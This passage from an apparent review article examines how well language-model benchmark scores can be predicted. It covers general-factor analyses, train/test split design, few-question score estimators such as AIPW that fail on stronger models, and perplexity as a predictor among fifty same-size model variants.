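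Zeng and Papailiopoulos found an even larger first component in a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores in only 23 percent of the cells. In four smaller tables with no missing scores, the first component explained 78 to 90 percent of the variance. The smaller table with the most benchmarks, 13, had only six models, and with that few models the first component would explain about 40 percent of the variance even in random numbers. The full table is more convincing evidence, since 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with the general component. A second component separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web search.

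In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing the type of task adds anything to the general component. They gave 54 open models from 23 families text versions of 13 psychological tasks, in five groups such as working memory and social reasoning. The first component explained 39 percent of the variance, which corresponds to a typical correlation between tasks of only about 0.34. It correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size, and removing the effect of size from every task lowered its share to 27 percent.

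Hou and colleagues then left out one family at a time and predicted its score on each task from the first component of the other 12 tasks. Adding the average of the other tasks in the same group lowered the error from 1.563 to 1.515, an improvement of 3.0 percent (interval −5.9 to 6.0 percent). The unit is the standard deviation across the training families' averages, so an error of 1.5 is large, and the first component probably also predicted a new family's score on a single task poorly.

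The wide interval alone is weak evidence against the groups. When Hou and colleagues simulated data with groups about as distinct as in human test results, the interval excluded zero in only 26 of 100 datasets. Comparing the true grouping with random ones was much more sensitive. In 97 of the simulated datasets, at most 5 percent of random groupings did as well as the true one. In the real data, 14.6 percent of all 600,600 groupings with the same group sizes did at least as well as the psychological one. This suggests that the groups matter less in these models than in people, although a direct comparison of the correlations was inconclusive.

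### How two early studies split their data

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) used 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by researchers. Each result is one model's score on one of 313 tasks, with zero to five worked examples in the prompt. The models come from six families and vary in size. They tried five ways of splitting these results.

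| What Ye and colleagues assigned to training or test data | What the rule could still learn from |
|---|---|
| Single results | The same model on the same task with a different number of examples |
| All results for one model on one task | Other sizes of the same family on that task |
| All sizes of one family on one task, with a given number of examples | The same family on that task with a different number of examples |
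| All results for one family on one task | The same family on other tasks, and other families on that task |
| All results for several families on several tasks | Those families on other tasks, and other families on those tasks |

R squared fell from above 0.95 with the first split to 0.86 with the last. Even the 0.86 partly reflects the rule's ability to predict which tasks are hard, because it pools hundreds of tasks. Three of the six families are also versions of one model, BIG-G, with similar training. Ye and colleagues describe their main tests as interpolation, because every family and every task appears somewhere in the training data. When their rules failed, they often predicted scores that were too high, and some predicted sudden jumps in ability that did not happen.

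Ruan and colleagues split their models by training compute instead. The 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 formed the training set, and the other 30 formed the test set. This split tests extrapolation to models trained with more compute, but it also separates models from the same family. The smallest Llama 2 was in the training set, and the two larger Llama 2 models were in the test set.

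Their rule reduces a model's standard benchmark scores to three components and uses those to forecast its accuracy on another task, such as unscrambling words. These forecasts were considerably more accurate than forecasts from compute. For arithmetic tasks, the researchers lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value because too many of the training models had nearly perfect scores. They also removed a mathematics benchmark from the inputs so that the forecast would not be trivial.

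The study could not use a compute cutoff to choose test models for the two agent benchmarks, because developers of proprietary models do not publish how much compute they used. It held out the best tenth of the models instead, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. The forecasts were close, but one or two test models are too few to show how reliable the method is.

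### When the new model is better than the old ones

A developer with a new leading model needs to forecast the score of a model that is better than any in the training data. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested this case with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. Each method estimated a new model's accuracy on the whole benchmark from its answers to only 50 questions.

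In one test, the researchers trained on a random three quarters of the models. In the other, they trained on the weakest half and tested on the best 30 percent. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

| Method | Random split | Train on the weakest half, test on the best 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 50 answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
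| Best of 10,000 such regressions | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| GP-IRT (estimates question difficulty and model ability) | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| AIPW (corrects the average of the answers) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With the random split, the best method's error was on average 42 percent lower than the plain average's. With stronger test models, the same method's error was nearly three times the plain average's, and it did worse on every benchmark.

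A simplified regression shows one reason. Suppose the training models average 45 percent with a standard deviation of 8 points, and the score on 50 questions has a sampling error of 7 points. The regression then shrinks any deviation from 45 by nearly half, because sampling error accounts for nearly half of the variance in the training models' 50-question scores. A new model that answers 90 percent of the questions correctly gets a forecast of about 70, even though its plain average has a standard error of only 4 points.

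When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of questions from 50 to 200, which should reduce this problem, the regression's error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1 points. The regression probably also learned its question weights from weak models, and those weights do not suit strong ones.

AIPW, short for augmented inverse propensity weighting, avoids most of the damage. For each new model, it fits a rule that predicts the model's answer to a question from the earlier models' answers to that question. It then estimates the full score as

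s̄ + (1 − n/N) · [p̄(rest) − p̄(sample)],

where s̄ is the model's average on the n sampled questions out of N, and p̄(rest) and p̄(sample) are the average predictions for the remaining and the sampled questions. If the rule predicts a lower score on the remaining questions, the sample was probably a little too easy, so the estimate goes down. If the rule is useless and predicts the same for every question, the bracket is zero and the plain average remains. AIPW was better than the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with the stronger test models, but its average advantage shrank from 30 to 13 percent.

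Zhang and colleagues also write that no method beats a plain average of twice as many answers. Their results do not support this for the random split, where the plain average of 100 answers had an error of 3.3 points and the best method with 50 answers had an error of 2.7 points. The claim is correct for models better than the training models, where the plain average of 100 answers had an error of 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 answers had an error of 4.0 points.

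Their second test is somewhat harsher than normal use, since a developer would not leave out the best half of the existing models. But for nearly all the methods, errors also tended to be larger for models whose pattern of right and wrong answers differed more from the training models' patterns. A model from an unfamiliar family could differ in this way even if its overall score is ordinary.

### Fifty variants of one model

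A predictor that works across a wide range of models can also fail among models of the same size. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. As models grow, their perplexity falls and their benchmark scores usually rise. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether perplexity still predicts performance when size is constant. They trained 50 variants of a one-billion-parameter model with different training objectives and data mixtures, fine-tuned each variant, and compared all 1,225 pairs.

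The variant with lower perplexity did better after fine-tuning in only 33 to 38 percent of pairs, depending on the type of task, so choosing by perplexity was worse than choosing at random. The reason is probably the training objective. Some variants were trained mainly to predict the next word, which is what perplexity measures, and others were trained to fill in missing passages, which seems to prepare them better for fine-tuning. If so, this is another case where a difference between groups reverses the relation between a predictor and performance.

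Perplexity on missing passages correctly ranked 61 to 70 percent of pairs, and few-shot accuracy on questions with retrieved documents correctly ranked 70 to 77 percent. A classifier that combined five such measures reached 73 to 75 percent over 20 random splits of 30 training and 20 test variants. It was little better than chance on the fifth of pairs with the most similar results and about 90 percent accurate on the fifth with the largest differences. The classifier is good enough to discard weak candidates, and its seven or eight highest-ranked variants always included the best one.

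All 50 variants come from the same base model, so a random split can't show whether the classifier would work for a different one. Zeng and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one type of task lost only a few percent of its accuracy on the others, but those tests used the same family of variants.

### Forecasts that survive stricter splits

Some forecasts remain accurate even when the researcher holds out whole families. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) estimates full benchmark scores from 10 percent of the questions. Its family test leaves out the Qwen, Google, Granite, Llama and 01-ai models in turn, about 20 to 60 models at a time. The best of eight methods had a typical error of 1.9 points and a Kendall's τ of 0.80, which means it ordered about nine in ten pairs correctly. The order of the models was easier to predict than their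 scores, since even the method with the largest error, 5.4 points, had a τ of 0.69.

Five model families are too few to show how poorly a predictor could do on the next one. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* predicts a model's remaining scores from its scores on five benchmarks. On a collection of tests for text-embedding models, R squared was 0.87 for one held-out family and 0.32 for another. The paper reports no intervals for these results because the families are few and too different to treat as a random sample.

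Testing a predictor on models released after it was fitted is another strict test. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 new models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The formulas predicted accuracy on single tasks well. This is stronger evidence than their original split because the researchers could not adjust the published formulas after seeing the results. However, some of the new models were successors to models in the training data, and the predictions required each new model's scores on the standard benchmarks.

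Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 27 models, predicting each model's benchmark scores from models released before it and a few of its own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But according to their description, they counted each known score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 30 published scores, revealing ten makes a third of the errors zero, so the median of all 30 is about the 25th percentile of the 20 real forecasts. If the errors are roughly exponentially distributed, the median error of the real forecasts would be about 9.7, 6.6 and 6.2 points. The first few scores would still help a lot, but most of the apparent gain from five to ten would come from counting known scores as perfect predictions.

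Their best set of five benchmarks has a median error of about four points, but it benefits from the same rule. They also chose those benchmarks using the same table they used for scoring, and they warn that the result does not measure performance on new models.

In a separate test, they hid a random half of each model's scores and forecast them with a median error of 4.6 points. With these forecasts filling the gaps, 84 percent of model pairs were in the right order on a given benchmark, as were 92 percent of pairs whose true scores differed by at least five points. However, in about two thirds of the pairs, only one score was a forecast and the other was real.

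Zeng and Papailiopoulos also removed all other models from a model's provider before forecasting its scores. The error did not increase significantly at their threshold of 0.01 (p = 0.011 and 0.094 on two measures). They conclude that the forecasts rely on models with similar scores rather than models from the same provider. A p-value of 0.011 is weak support for no effect, but their explanation is plausible. Removing models with very similar scores, from any provider, increased the error significantly, and so did training on the oldest third of the models instead of the middle third. If rival companies release models with similar strengths at about the same time, holding out one company's models leaves close substitutes in the training data, and holding out all later models would be a stricter test.
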